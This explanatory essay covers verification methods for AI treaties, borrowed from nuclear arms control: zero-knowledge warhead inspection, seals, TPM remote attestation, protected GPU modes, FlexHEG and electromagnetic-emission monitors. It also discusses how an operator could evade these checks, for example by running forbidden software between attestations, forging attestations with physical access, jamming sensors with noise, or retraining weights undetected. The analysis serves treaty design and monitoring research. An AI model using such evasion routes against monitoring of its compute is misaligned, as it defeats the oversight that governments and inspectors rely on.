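Physics World's *Nuclear-inspection protocol inspired by game of marbles* explains the principle with two cups of marbles. Alice wants to prove to Bob that both cups contain the same number of marbles without revealing the number, *N*. She brings two buckets and says that each already holds 100 − *N* marbles. Bob decides which cup she empties into which bucket, then counts the marbles in each bucket. If both contain 100, he has some evidence that the cups held the same number, but he still doesn't know *N*.

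For a warhead, the buckets are *bubble detectors*, small tubes full of tiny droplets. When a neutron hits a droplet, the droplet can turn into a visible bubble. The tubes need no electronics, which makes it harder for either side to tamper with them. In the version described by Glaser, Barak and Goldston, in *Toward a Secure Inspection System for Nuclear Warhead Verification Without Information Barrier*, the inspection goes roughly as follows:

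1. The inspector selects a reference warhead, preferably from a deployed missile. The operator puts it and the warhead under test into closed containers.
2. The two sides agree on a number, *N*max, which is how many bubbles a detector would show if it stood in the neutron beam with nothing in front of it.
3. The inspector announces which way the containers should face and where the detectors should stand.
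4. The operator knows the design, so it can work out how many bubbles each detector will gain behind a real warhead. It secretly exposes the detectors to neutrons beforehand, to give each one a "preload" that makes up the difference from *N*max. It prepares two sets of detectors in this way and covers them so that the inspector cannot see the bubbles.
5. The inspector decides which set goes behind the reference warhead and which goes behind the warhead under test.
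6. The operator exposes both objects to the same number of neutrons.
7. The inspector counts the bubbles. If the objects match, every detector should show about *N*max.

Suppose that *N*max is 1,000 and that there are only three detectors. The preloads are right for a real warhead, but the object under test is a fake that absorbs neutrons differently:

| Detector | Preload | Bubbles added behind a real warhead | Total | Bubbles added behind the fake | Total |
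|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 700 | 300 | 1,000 | 420 | 1,120 |
| 2 | 450 | 550 | 1,000 | 550 | 1,000 |
| 3 | 200 | 800 | 1,000 | 690 | 890 |

The inspector sees three readings of 1,000 behind the real warhead, a number both sides knew in advance. The inspector would need to see the preloads to calculate the secret numbers, which are 300, 550 and 800.

The operator could try to cheat by preparing a special set for the fake, with preloads of 580, 450 and 310, which would bring the fake's totals to exactly 1,000. But the operator does not know which object the inspector will put in front of which set. If the special set ends up behind the reference warhead, its totals will be 880, 1,000 and 1,110. The operator therefore has a 50% chance of going undetected once, and a one in 32 chance, or about 3%, of going undetected five times in a row with fresh detectors. Cheating also puts the operator's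 secrets at risk, because the wrong totals contain information about the real warhead.

Real totals would vary around 1,000 because neutrons arrive at random. The number of bubbles follows a Poisson distribution, whose typical scatter is the square root of the average, or about 32 for an average of 1,000. The fake's total of 1,120 is 120 above the average, nearly four times the typical scatter, which would hardly ever happen by chance.

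The scatter must not reveal anything either. If the operator could preload exactly 700 bubbles every time, only the 300 from the warhead would vary, and the totals would scatter by about 17 instead of 32. The inspector could then work out the secret 300 by measuring the scatter over many inspections. The preload therefore has to be random too, with an average of 700. The sum of two independent Poisson numbers is also a Poisson number, so the total scatters by 32 whatever the warhead's design.

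### Tests and objections

Glaser and colleagues first simulated the protocol on a computer, using a standard test object made of rings of tungsten and other materials. In the simulated fake, lead replaced the tungsten. They set the test so that it would wrongly reject 5% of genuine objects, which the inspector could then measure again. With 60 to 65 detectors, the test missed fewer than 1% of the fakes.

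Replacing uranium-235 with uranium-238 would be a subtler deception than replacing tungsten with lead, because the two isotopes affect the fast neutrons in the original design in much the same way. Glaser and Goldston (2015), in *A Zero-Knowledge Protocol for Nuclear Warhead Verification*, therefore proposed a second measurement with slower neutrons. They simulated it on a plutonium ball with the share of plutonium-239 lowered from 93.7% to 81.2%.

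Researchers have since carried out the measurement with real neutrons, using patterns of aluminium and steel cubes instead of warheads and a row of seven bubble detectors. When the test object matched the reference, the totals showed only random scatter. The method clearly exposed three fakes in which the researchers had rearranged the pattern or added or removed a steel cube. The result for a fourth fake, with aluminium in place of one steel cube, was suspicious but less certain, since a genuine object would produce a deviation that large about 1.3% of the time. The experiment supports the basic physics, but a test with seven detectors and a few metal cubes is weak evidence of how well the method would work on a warhead.

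A panel of researchers at Sandia National Laboratories, a US weapons laboratory, examined the idea in detail. *Zero Knowledge Protocol*, by Marleau, Brubaker and colleagues, reports that the panel saw no way around the need for a golden warhead. Without one, every object the operator has declared could match every other and still be equivalent to an empty container. The protocol makes the problem somewhat worse, because an ordinary template is a recording, but here the reference warhead itself has to be present at each inspection, and the inspector has to be sure that nobody has replaced it since the last one.

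The panel also worried about honest mistakes. If the operator places a warhead slightly out of line, the edges of its parts will show up in the totals. If the neutron source fails to switch on, the inspector sees the bare preloads and learns everything. Even a tiny error could reveal information if it is repeated over many readings. Suppose the source always delivers 1% too few neutrons. In the example above, the first detector would then be 3 bubbles short on average and the third 8 short. A scatter of 32 hides this in any single inspection. But in an average over a thousand readings, the scatter shrinks to about 1, and the inspector could tell the two detectors apart.

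Some of these leaks have possible remedies. The operator could shuffle the detectors before anyone counts the bubbles, so that the inspector sees that something is wrong but not where. Glaser and Goldston suggest photographing the detectors without developing the film. The operator would examine the detectors in private and release them only if they contained no secrets. The inspector could then develop the film and compare the detectors with the photographs to check that the operator had not altered them. But this also lets the operator withhold an embarrassing result and blame faulty equipment, so the treaty would need a rule for such cases.

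The Sandia panel was more positive about letting the inspector choose at the last minute which detectors go with which object. Marleau and colleagues note that this reduces the need to authenticate the equipment and would also work with other kinds of measurement. The last-minute choice may be the most useful part of the scheme, since it deals with the joint-trust problem without requiring either side to trust a closed box.

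### Seals, cameras and a factory gate

Once a warhead has passed, it is much easier for an inspector to check that nobody has swapped it than to repeat the whole measurement every month. Inspectors call this *continuity of knowledge*, and the simplest tool for it is a seal on the container. One type uses an adhesive full of reflective particles, which the inspector spreads over a joint or weld and photographs. The particles settle in a random pattern that nobody can easily reproduce, so the inspector can compare it with the photograph on the next visit to check for tampering.

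The seal reveals nothing about the warhead's design, because it shows only whether the container has been opened. That is enough for a warhead, which nobody can rebuild without opening the container, but a software update could change an AI system and leave every seal intact. If a seal breaks by accident, the inspector has to measure the warhead again, and a stored template is useful for this.

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that civilian nuclear material is not diverted to weapons, relies heavily on seals and cameras. *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?* (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari) reports that the agency carries out about 3,000 verification activities a year at more than 1,300 facilities. That is little more than two per facility, so equipment has to cover most of the time in between. The paper also finds, from a database of 33 treaties,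 that international organisations use remote monitoring eight to nine times as often as states that inspect each other directly.

States can also keep inspectors at a site for years. Under the INF Treaty, thirty American inspectors lived next to a missile factory at Votkinsk in Russia for thirteen years, and Soviet (later Russian) inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. The treaty banned the SS-20 missile, which Votkinsk had produced, but still allowed the factory to make the longer-range SS-25. The first stages of the two missiles looked much alike from outside, so a satellite photograph of a container leaving the factory could not have shown which missile was inside.

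The inspectors watched every lorry that left the gate and could examine loads big enough to hold an SS-20. They did not need to see the production line, since the Soviet army could not use a banned missile until it left the factory. The Soviet Union therefore had to reveal how many large missiles it shipped and when, but not how it made them. The arrangement also avoided gaps between visits.

A gate post can fail if the operator takes something out by another route, so the inspectors had to watch the perimeter as well. It also covers only one factory. Even if the post at Votkinsk had still been open, it would not have caught the new cruise missile that Russia deployed in 2017 unless Russia had built it there.

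### Three inspections or seven

Permanent posts were unattainable in the early 1960s, when even a few visits were controversial. The United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismographs could detect underground explosions but could not always distinguish them from earthquakes, so inspectors would have to visit the sites of suspicious tremors. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) recounts that by early 1963 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, had offered three on-site inspections a year, while the United States wanted seven.

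Suppose there were 100 unexplained tremors a year and ten were secret tests. If inspectors picked tremors at random, three visits would have a 27% chance of reaching at least one test site, and seven would have a 53% chance. In practice they would have done better by picking the most suspicious tremors. Seven visits were clearly better than three, but no calculation could show that 53% was enough and 27% was not. Daley argues that both numbers were political judgements about how much uncertainty each government should accept.

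The Soviet side had a reason to keep the number of inspections low, since every visit was also an opportunity for espionage. The two sides also disagreed about procedures and treaty language, so the talks did not fail over the number alone. The treaty they signed later that year banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but not underground tests, the only kind that would have required on-site inspections.

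### Sites that nobody declared

Seals and cameras work only where they are installed. The IAEA originally concentrated on facilities that states had declared, checking their records and measuring the nuclear material. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) found that this system repeatedly failed to detect undeclared facilities. In the most serious case, Iraq came close to developing nuclear weapons despite regular inspections.

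After Iraq, governments strengthened the system. Many states have since accepted an Additional Protocol, which requires them to declare more sites and makes it much easier for inspectors to visit a suspicious one. The IAEA also uses tips from national intelligence agencies, which have the satellites and spies that it lacks.

Baker found no known major failure of this stronger system as of 2023. That is encouraging, although an undiscovered violation would not appear in the record. The older failures were less disastrous than they might have been. In every case, either somebody discovered the secret programme or the state abandoned it before it had a bomb. A nuclear programme takes years and needs large amounts of rare material, which leaves time to detect it later if it is missed at first.

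### What remains in late 2026

Inspections between the two largest nuclear powers, the United States and Russia, have apparently ended. The last ones, under New START, stopped in March 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, and the treaty expired in February 2026.

The IAEA still carries out inspections, mainly in the countries that have promised not to acquire nuclear weapons (all but about ten). A worldwide network of 337 facilities also listens for nuclear tests and samples the air for traces of them. Its operators cannot send inspectors to the site of a suspicious explosion because the 1996 Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which would allow this, has never entered into force. Neither system checks warheads. The attribute and template instruments have worked in demonstrations, but inspectors have not yet used them under any arms-control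 treaty to decide whether a warhead is real. The United States and Russia came closest in the 1990s, when they planned to measure plutonium from dismantled weapons at a storage site in Mayak. Russia then decided to store only plutonium it had already converted into unclassified shapes, so nobody could tell whether it had come from a warhead.

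## A computer that reports a hash of its own software

Many ordinary computers already contain a small security chip, called a *Trusted Platform Module* (TPM), that is similar to the hashing device Mittelsteadt wanted to fit to drones. The chip keeps a record of the programs the computer starts and signs a report of them on request. This procedure, *remote attestation*, lets a company keep tampered laptops off its network. An inspector could use it to check a server on another continent every hour without seeing any code.

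### How the report works

1. When the computer starts, a piece of code that nobody can change hashes the first program before running it. That program hashes the next one before running it, and so on. Engineers call each of these hashes a *measurement*.
2. The TPM adds each measurement to a register by the rule new = H(old, measurement), where H is the hash function. Osborn and Challener (2013) explain that software cannot set the register directly. It can only submit another measurement, and the register returns to its starting value only when the computer restarts.
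3. The inspector sends a fresh random number, as with the drone's hashing device, so that the operator cannot reuse an old report.
4. The TPM signs the random number together with a hash of the register, using a secret key inside the chip. Arthur and Challener, in *Platform Configuration Registers*, call the result a quote.
5. The operator also sends a log of all the measurements in order. According to *TPM2 Quote*, a technical tutorial, the log needs no signature of its own, because the inspector can repeat the chaining and see whether it leads to the signed value.

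This example illustrates the chaining with a toy hash function that multiplies the old value by 37, adds the measurement and keeps the last three digits. In each run, the register starts at 0 and the computer loads three programs. In the second run, somebody has altered the operating system.

| Program | Certified measurement | Register | Measurement in second run | Register |
|---|---|---|---|---|
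| Boot loader | 412 | 412 | 412 | 412 |
| Operating system | 275 | 519 | 906 | 150 |
| AI program | 638 | 841 | 638 | 188 |

The inspector expects 841 and receives 188. The log shows that the operating system changed, so the log's later entries cannot be trusted. The operating system hashes the AI program, and the altered version could have submitted the old value, 638, and started a different program. It could not hide its own hash, because the boot loader had submitted that before the operating system started.

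With the toy function, the altered operating system could still bring the register back to 841 by submitting 291 as the third measurement. Nobody can feasibly find such a number when the register uses SHA-256.

The log gives the inspector more information than a single hash would. *RFC 9334* (2023), an attestation framework from the internet standards body IETF, warns that this evidence reveals a great deal about a device's internal state. An inspector who recognises the hash of an outdated program knows which flaws an attacker could use. The framework lets one party examine the evidence and pass only a verdict to another, so a neutral body could read the log and tell the inspector's government only "pass" or "fail".

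### AI servers in protected mode

The main processor of an AI server sends most calculations to AI chips, usually *GPUs* (graphics processing units). Administrators can normally read or change anything in the server's memory. Newer processors and GPUs therefore offer a protected mode, or *trusted execution environment*, which encrypts a program's memory and blocks access from the rest of the machine, including the owner's operating system. The processor and each GPU sign separate attestations, and the program can check a GPU's attestation before sending data to that GPU.

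Two sides that distrust each other can then share a computation. The operator supplies an encrypted model and the inspector supplies encrypted test questions, but first both read the program that will run the test. If the program can output only a pass or a fail, it works much like the information barrier around a warhead. Baker and colleagues report that Nvidia, Huawei, Graphcore and Google have built or announced versions of this technology for their AI chips. The UK AI Security Institute has also tried it in a pilot of confidential safety tests with Anthropic, an AI developer, and OpenMined, which makes privacy software.

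In *Attestable Audits*, Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025) use protected modes to tie a test result to the exact model tested. A protected program starts from a public software image and attests to it, so that the operator and auditor know what software will receive their secrets. The operator uploads the model, and the auditor uploads the test code and questions. The program hashes all three, runs the test and publishes a signed statement that binds the score to the hashes. Each time a user sends the deployed model a question, another protected program retrieves this statement, hashes the model and stops if the hash doesn't match the one in the statement. The user gets the answer with signed evidence that it came from the audited model.

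Schnabl and colleagues built a prototype on Amazon's protected processors, without GPUs, and ran a small version of Meta's Llama 3.1 model with rounded weights. The model produced 1.84 tokens (words or parts of words) a second, compared with 202 on an unprotected GPU. The cost of 100,000 tokens rose from $0.12 to $5.80, about 48 times as much. Most of the increase came from the lack of a GPU, and they expect an overhead as small as fivefold with protected GPUs.

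They rounded the weights because the full model would not fit. Their protocol can do the rounding inside a protected area and sign a statement linking the hashes of the two versions. An operator could then deploy the full model based on an audit of the rounded one. But the statement proves only that one model came from the other, not that they behave alike. On a standard test of knowledge, the rounded model answered 51.4% of the questions correctly and the full one 58.9%, though their set-ups also differed in other ways. If rounding also weakened a dangerous ability, an audit of the rounded model might miss that ability.

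### Loaded in March, checked in June

A valid signature proves that a chip with a genuine key recorded software with these hashes, but not that the software is acceptable. A program with a hidden backdoor gets an equally valid signature, so somebody must examine the software and put its hash on a list of approved values. Signing the result of a badly designed safety test also does not correct the flaws in the test.

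The signature also doesn't prove that the software has stayed the same since it was loaded. If a server starts on 1 March and somebody alters a program in its memory on 2 March, the register still holds the original value when the inspector asks for it in June. The inspector's random number shows only that the signature is new, and the IETF points out that a device may have generated the signed values long before it signed them. Security researchers call this the gap between *time of check* and *time of use*.

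Restarting the software often is the simplest way to narrow the gap. In Schnabl and colleagues' scheme, each user session runs on a fresh protected machine with empty memory, so a change cannot outlast the session. This would be expensive for a training run that takes months. The Linux operating system can instead keep hashing program files as it opens them, which detects new programs but not changes to one already in memory.

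Researchers have designed a circuit for small embedded processors that records when the program memory last changed, and the signed report includes that time. If the last change came before the inspection, the inspector knows that the program has not changed since. This would be harder on an AI server, where most of the memory changes constantly. The circuit would have to monitor only the areas that hold code and finished weights, and it couldn't monitor the weights during training.

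An operator might also shut the server down, run forbidden software overnight and restart the certified version in the morning. A TPM's signed report includes a count of restarts, so the inspector could see that the server had restarted between two reports, but not what software it had run in between. A crash or a power cut would also raise the count, so the operator would have to explain some harmless restarts.

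Baker and colleagues would rely on *secure boot*, which prevents a chip from starting unapproved system software. The approved software could then sign a certificate for every job, recording which code and data produced which model or output. If nobody can disable secure boot, the operator may be unable to run a job without a certificate. The certificates would then cover the time between reports, which ordinary attestation does not.

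### Approving updates

Because every patch changes the hash, somebody has to certify each version, but one certification can cover many machines. Intel's *PCR Definitions* describes a register whose value depends only on the version of the BIOS, a computer's built-in start-up software, so the value is identical on every server with that version. An inspector who has approved the version once can recognise it on 50,000 servers.

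The inspector needs both the log and the final register value for this. If a server runs ten programs and the inspector has approved three versions of each, there are 3¹⁰, or 59,049, permitted combinations, each with its own final value. With the log, the inspector can check each program separately against a list of only 30 hashes.

Old versions also have to be removed from the approved list. Otherwise, an operator could reinstall one with a known security flaw and use the flaw to change the program after the TPM has measured it. Schnabl and colleagues' attestations identify the software image, so users can reject a version once someone finds a flaw in it.

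Urgent patches are especially difficult to handle. If approval takes two weeks, the operator's servers remain open to attack until then. But if the operator may install a patch before the inspector examines it, the operator could run forbidden code for those two weeks. A treaty could allow immediate installation if the operator kept a copy of each patch for the inspector and the copy's hash had to match the log. The inspector would then learn what had run, but up to two weeks afterward, too late to stop the theft of a model.

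With secure boot, the chip's manufacturer usually approves the software. Baker and colleagues think it may be feasible to give the inspector this power instead by changing the cryptographic keys. But the inspector could then hold up every update, which few governments would accept from a rival.

### Published code, secret code and slot machines

Apple deals with approval by publishing its software. Its Private Cloud Compute service, which handles AI requests too demanding for an iPhone, lists every release in a public log that nobody can alter unnoticed. An iPhone sends a request only to a server whose attestation matches an entry in the log. Outside researchers can examine each release and go back to it years later if they learn of a new kind of flaw. Apple has released the source code of only some components, so researchers have to study the machine code of the rest.

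An operator with design secrets is unlikely to publish all its code. It could instead let inspectors read the code in a closed room and take away only the hash. This would reveal much less to the world, but the inspectors would have to return for each update to read at least the lines that changed. They would also have to return to check the approved code for any new kind of flaw discovered later.

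Schnabl and colleagues publish the software image and the instructions for building it, so that anyone can reproduce the image's hash, but keep the model's weights and the test questions secret. This suits a model that runs on standard software, but a company that has spent years making its own software faster may want to keep that software secret too.

Slot machine regulators have long checked code that manufacturers keep secret. In Nevada and many other places, a manufacturer submits its program to the regulator or an approved laboratory, which examines it and keeps a hash of the approved version. Inspectors go to casinos, hash the programs installed in the machines and compare the results with the stored hash. Manufacturers must get approval for each new version. The casino and its customers never see the code, and the manufacturer accepts the arrangement because it can't sell machines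 there otherwise.

An employee of the regulator once defeated the system. In the early 1990s, Ronald Harris, a computer specialist at the Nevada Gaming Control Board, altered the equipment that inspectors used to check slot machines so that it planted a cheating program in them. The authorities caught him in 1995, after an accomplice won a $100,000 jackpot in Atlantic City at keno, a lottery-like game. Harris had used his knowledge of the game's program to predict the winning numbers.

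Both halves of the fraud are relevant to AI. A tool that reads software may also be able to change it, so an operator has one more reason to examine the inspector's equipment. A person who reads secret code to certify it may also learn how to exploit it, even without taking a copy. Building the checking tool jointly, as with the warhead instruments, would have made the first half of the fraud harder but would not have prevented the keno fraud.

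### Whether rivals can trust the same chip

Attestation replaces trust in the operator with trust in the chip and its manufacturer. The IETF warns that anyone who compromises the factory where chips receive their signing keys can forge evidence. If the factory generates a key outside the chip and copies it in, somebody may keep a second copy. Generating the key inside the chip is safer, but the inspector must still be sure that the public key used to check the signatures came from that chip.

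For the United States and China, the choice of manufacturer is therefore a problem. If a Chinese data centre used Huawei chips, American inspectors might suspect that the Chinese government had the keys. If it used Nvidia chips, the Chinese operator might worry about an American backdoor. Either way, the chips would be in the operator's building, where its engineers could work on them undisturbed.

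A chip can be compromised long before it reaches the building. *Analyzing Collusion Threats in the Semiconductor Supply Chain* (2025), from the US standards agency NIST, places the risk of hidden malicious circuits mainly in design and manufacture. *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Ilhan, Withers and colleagues, 2026) surveys ways to check a chip during these stages and finds that none gives sufficient protection by itself. It recommends combining several, with the strictest checks for the most critical chips, and suggests neutral verification authorities to help overcome the industry's secrecy. The hidden flaws it describes cannot be patched once the chips are in use, as *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) notes.

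Inspectors could select chips at random, as is done with warhead instruments. Suppose a data centre has 10,000 AI chips and the operator has tampered with 100 of them. If inspectors choose 300 at random and take them apart, the chance that they get at least one bad chip is about 95%. At $30,000 a chip, the price Baker and colleagues quote for Nvidia's H100, this would cost $9 million, which is affordable for a treaty between great powers. Recognising a bad chip is harder. Baker and colleagues list how to compare a scan of a finished chip with its design as an open research problem, and the operator's supplier would have to disclose that design. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes a framework for AI audits that requires destructive testing of chips only at its highest level of assurance, a level the framework's developers consider not yet feasible.

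Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the same audit on protected hardware from different manufacturers, so that each party can rely on the attestation it trusts. This would make cheating harder, because an American and a Chinese chip, for example, would have to fail in the same way to produce the same false result. But the operator would have to load its secret model into both chips, and a flaw in either could leak it.

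### A separate guard for the AI chip

Baker and colleagues think the attestation features of current AI chips are unlikely to be robust. Chip companies compete on speed, and security can reduce speed or delay a product. The experts they interviewed recommended a separate area of the chip used only for security. Leading AI chips, such as Nvidia's, lack one. Fixing a hardware flaw might require replacing the chips, and replacing four million H100s would cost $120 billion.

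*Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees* (FlexHEG) would move the checking to a separate secure processor connected to the AI chip. Scher and Thiergart explain that this processor could save snapshots of the AI chip's memory, compare them with the work the operator has declared, and control which other chips it may communicate with. A protective enclosure would destroy the chip if somebody tried to tamper with it. Designers could keep the secure processor simple and rarely change it, even if the AI chip changes every year. The two sides could also agree on new rules later and load them as software, which is why proponents call the guarantees flexible. Every change to those rules would need the same careful approval as any other update.

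Such a processor could also enforce the agreement by blocking forbidden work, so the inspector would not have to react in time to stop a violation. One version would slow the chips down unless they regularly received a digital licence confirming compliance. However, whoever issues the licences could shut down a rival's AI industry during a crisis. Baker and colleagues therefore suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement, or a milder version in which the operator issues its own licences and the inspector only watches. The milder version would protect the operator from a shutdown but could not block a violation before it starts.

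In late 2024, Scher and Thiergart optimistically thought that engineers could design and test one version in less than two years and then add it to existing chips. In July 2025, Baker and colleagues wrote that somebody still had to design or find suitable monitoring devices and tamper-proof server enclosures.

Physical security is the weakest part of all these schemes. *Research Directions for Verifiable Crypto-Physically Secure TEEs* (2024) describes protected modes that rely on the manufacturer being honest and are not secure against people with physical access. Since then, researchers with access to the hardware have defeated the protected modes of current server processors, in some cases well enough to forge attestations. A cloud customer can reasonably accept this risk, because the cloud company would lose its business if it attacked its customers' data. In a treaty, the inspected party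 has physical access to the hardware and may have a state's money and laboratories.

For secure boot, Baker and colleagues would accept a chip that can be broken, as long as tampering leaves evidence that inspectors could look for on random visits or with cameras. Seals and cameras would then protect the chip, and attestation would detect software changes that leave the seal intact. Cankaya and colleagues would avoid the dispute over whose chip to trust by monitoring the data centre's traffic without a processor that both sides must trust.

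## A sensor that reads electromagnetic emissions

Attestation fails if the operator can break or forge the chip that signs the report. A radio receiver that picks up a computer's electromagnetic emissions needs no chip or software inside the machine, which is one reason to use it as a sensor for Mittelsteadt's drone. The idea comes from computer security, where malware that takes over a device can also disable any security program running on it. In 2015 DARPA launched a programme called Leveraging the Analog Domain for Security (LADS), with a budget of $36 million, according to OODA Loop's *Cybersecurity* (2016). DARPA's *LADS* describes a separate monitor that would use a device's emissions, sound, heat or power consumption to confirm which software it is running.

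The programme, now complete, aimed to protect a device's owner from intruders. Its results do not apply directly to a treaty, under which the owner is the suspected party.

### Why running code gives off a pattern

A processor works in steps timed by a clock, which ticks 16 million times a second on a small controller. The current the processor draws at each tick depends on the instructions it is carrying out, and changing currents give off radio waves. *IDEA* (Khan, Sehatbakhsh et al., 2019) compares the processor to an inefficient, accidental AM radio transmitter. The clock provides a steady wave and the program varies the wave's strength, so a receiver tuned to the clock's frequency can pick up those variations.

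Loops, which repeat the same instructions many times, are especially easy to recognise. If each pass takes 20 ticks of a 16 MHz clock, the loop runs 800,000 times a second, and the receiver picks up a strong peak at 16 MHz and weaker ones on either side, at 15.2 and 16.8 MHz. Adding a one-tick instruction slows the loop to about 762,000 passes a second and moves both side peaks 38 kHz closer to the centre.

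The pattern is never exactly the same twice. Different inputs send a program down different paths, and the processor sometimes has to wait for data from slower memory, which delays everything that follows.

### Recording a baseline

Khan and colleagues' system, IDEA, deals with this variation roughly as follows:

1. Engineers run the trusted program on an unmodified device with many different inputs and record the emissions.
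2. They cut the recording into overlapping snippets of about 5 microseconds (millionths of a second), group similar snippets together and store the average of each group in a dictionary.
3. The monitor cuts the emissions of the device under test into snippets of the same length and finds the most similar dictionary entry for each.
4. It squares the differences between the signal and these entries, averages them over a short period and raises an alarm if the average exceeds a threshold.

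A toy dictionary might have two entries, 2-5-3 and 4-4-1. A snippet of 2-5-4 differs from the first entry by 1 in one place, so its squared error is 1. A snippet of 7-1-6 is closest to the second entry, but its squared error is 9 + 9 + 25 = 43. With a threshold of 10, only 7-1-6 would raise an alarm.

When Khan and colleagues halved the length of the snippets, the dictionary could match unfamiliar programs too. When they made the snippets four times as long, even the permitted program no longer matched.

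Nobody can record everything a large program might do, because twenty nested yes-or-no decisions can produce over a million paths. A drone's emergency landing routine might therefore set off a false alarm the first time it runs.

### What the experiments found

Mittelsteadt's figure of more than 99% apparently comes from IDEA, in which Khan and colleagues placed an antenna 1 to 3 metres from a test board running one of three small programs. They attacked the board with ransomware that encrypted just 16 bytes, code that sent bursts of network packets, and changes to the program itself. Their headline figure of 99.5% is the *area under the curve* (AUC), which is the chance that a randomly chosen infected run looks more suspicious than a randomly chosen clean one, not a detection rate. Guessing would score 50%.

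Changes to the program were the hardest to detect and are the closest to what an operator would do under a treaty. Khan and colleagues tested only 22 runs with such changes. To catch all 22, they had to accept false alarms in up to 1% of clean runs for two of the programs and up to 12% for the third. If that third program ran once a minute, the monitor could raise more than 170 false alarms a day.

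*EMMA* (Sehatbakhsh, Nazari and colleagues, 2019) uses emissions to detect when a device hashes a spare clean copy of its code, a trick that could also fool the drone's hashing device. A trusted computer sends the device a random challenge, and the device computes a checksum (a short value similar to a hash) of its program memory. Meanwhile, a $30 radio receiver with a probe 10 cm above the processor checks that the device is running the genuine checksum loop. Redirecting the loop to a clean copy adds at least one clock tick to each 20-tick step, which moves the peaks as in the example above. The device could also forward the challenge to another computer, but that takes at least 0.8 milliseconds, a delay the receiver can detect.

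EMMA needs some access to code, because the trusted computer calculates the expected checksum from its own copy. However, the inspector might need only a copy of the checking code, which need not be secret. Once the checksum and the emissions have shown that the checking code is genuine, that code can hash the rest of the memory, and the inspector can compare the result with the hash stored at the inspection.

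One LADS contract helped pay for both systems. The contract's final report, *Computational Activity Monitoring by Externally Leveraging Involuntary Analog Signals (CAMELIA)* by Zajic, Prvulovic and colleagues (2021), describes larger tests, including one in which a medical syringe pump ran 2,000 times over 24 hours.

| Source | Device | Change | Violations detected | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
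| Khan and colleagues | Test board, antenna at 1–3 m | Modified program, 22 runs | All, at the false-alarm rates shown | Up to 1% for two programs, up to 12% for a third |
| Khan and colleagues | Three machines controlled by an Arduino Uno, magnetic probe | Hijacked or altered control software, 75 runs | All | None in 75 clean runs |
| Sehatbakhsh and colleagues | Arduino Uno, probe at 10 cm | Four ways of faking a checksum, 10 runs each | All | None |
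| Zajic and colleagues | Syringe pump controlled by an Arduino | Hijacked control software, 1,000 runs | All | 3 in 1,000 clean runs |
| Zajic and colleagues | Commercial robot arm | Altered motor software, 1,000 runs | More than 98.2% | Fewer than 0.2% |

The two tests with 1,000 runs are the best evidence. Khan and colleagues used 25 clean runs for each machine, and a monitor that raises no false alarms in 25 clean runs could still have a true false-alarm rate as high as 11%.

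### From an Arduino to a drone or an AI server

The Arduino Uno is a hobbyist's circuit board with a 16 MHz processor that runs one program at a time. A military drone may have several much faster processors and an operating system that switches between many programs. Even on a small Linux computer, the operating system's activity raised the shortest insertion IDEA could reliably detect from about 200 instructions to 800. Khan and colleagues left larger programs and processors with several cores (units that run programs side by side) to future work.

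Zajic and colleagues later monitored several cores at once, including on a mobile phone, with false alarms in under 2% of cases. They acknowledge that their method could miss malware if two cores start the same program in exactly the same way and the malware changes the emissions only slightly. This is a concern for AI servers, because a GPU has thousands of arithmetic units that carry out the same instructions in parallel.

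A monitor of this kind may also fail to detect retraining, the most important change an operator could make. Retraining changes a model's weights but not the program that multiplies them, so a retrained model of the same size would run almost the same instructions in the same order. The emissions also depend slightly on the numbers being processed, but a monitor like IDEA has to tolerate such variation, or every new input would trigger an alarm. These tests used small utilities and machine controllers, so the results do not show whether the monitor would detect different weights.

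### Ageing parts, heat and interference

A baseline can go out of date within hours. In Sehatbakhsh and colleagues' tests, the Arduino's clock drifted after about an hour of continuous use, and false alarms rose sharply after the second hour. When they measured the peaks relative to the clock's actual frequency, the false alarms disappeared for the rest of the 24-hour test.

Differences between copies of the same device caused a similar problem. Zajic and colleagues recorded a baseline on one circuit board and used it to monitor 30 boards of the same model. Without a clock correction, 13 of the boards set off the alarm almost every time, but none did with the correction. Inspectors might therefore need only one baseline for a fleet of identical drones.

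*Utilizing electromagnetic emanations for out-of-band*, a paper from the company Red Balloon Security, comes closer to testing real ageing than a one-day test does. It reports tests on 16 industrial control modules, with baselines recorded months earlier. The monitor detected every attack and was 98% accurate overall. However, a drone may stay in service for twenty years, and its operator will replace parts. Inspectors could record a new baseline on each visit, but they would first have to verify again that the drone was running the certified software.

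Interference is harder to correct. When Khan and colleagues added artificial noise to their recordings, the AUC was 99.6% with a signal 100 times as strong as the noise, 95% at ten times, and only 67% at about three times. A receiver can filter out devices whose clocks run at other frequencies, but a data centre may contain thousands of identical servers with almost the same clock frequency. Sehatbakhsh and colleagues connected eight Arduinos to one receiver and checked them in turn, but with sixteen there was too much noise.

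An operator could exploit this by running noisy equipment near the sensor. The inspector could raise the threshold to stop the false alarms, but then small changes to the software would go undetected. Otherwise, the inspector could not tell a real violation from the noise without another inspection.

### Whether the sensor leaks "just enough"

Mittelsteadt's claim that the sensor leaks "just enough" depends on the signal being too garbled to reveal the design. Through LADS, however, DARPA wanted a monitor that could tell from such signals which instruction a device was executing or which part of its memory it was using. Zajic and colleagues made considerable progress towards this. For three small programs, they reconstructed the path that execution took through the code with about 99% accuracy using a nearby probe, and more than 95% from a metre away. They had the programs' code to train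 on, which an inspector would not have.

Neural networks are a special case because some of their design can be recovered without the code. In *Can one hear the shape of a neural network?*, Maia, Xiao and colleagues (2021) put a $3 magnetic sensor on a GPU's power cable and recovered the detailed layout of the network the GPU was running, along with its *hyperparameters*, the settings its designers chose. They needed only the signal from one query and the size of the input, but not its content. The method worked on a broad range of networks, including randomly generated ones.

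Maia and colleagues explain that this is possible because a network runs its layers one after another, which leaves a sequence in the signal. This weakens Mittelsteadt's argument. The emissions from a jumble of programs may well be unreadable, but a neural network is unusually regular, and it is the part of the system an AI developer is most likely to want to hide.

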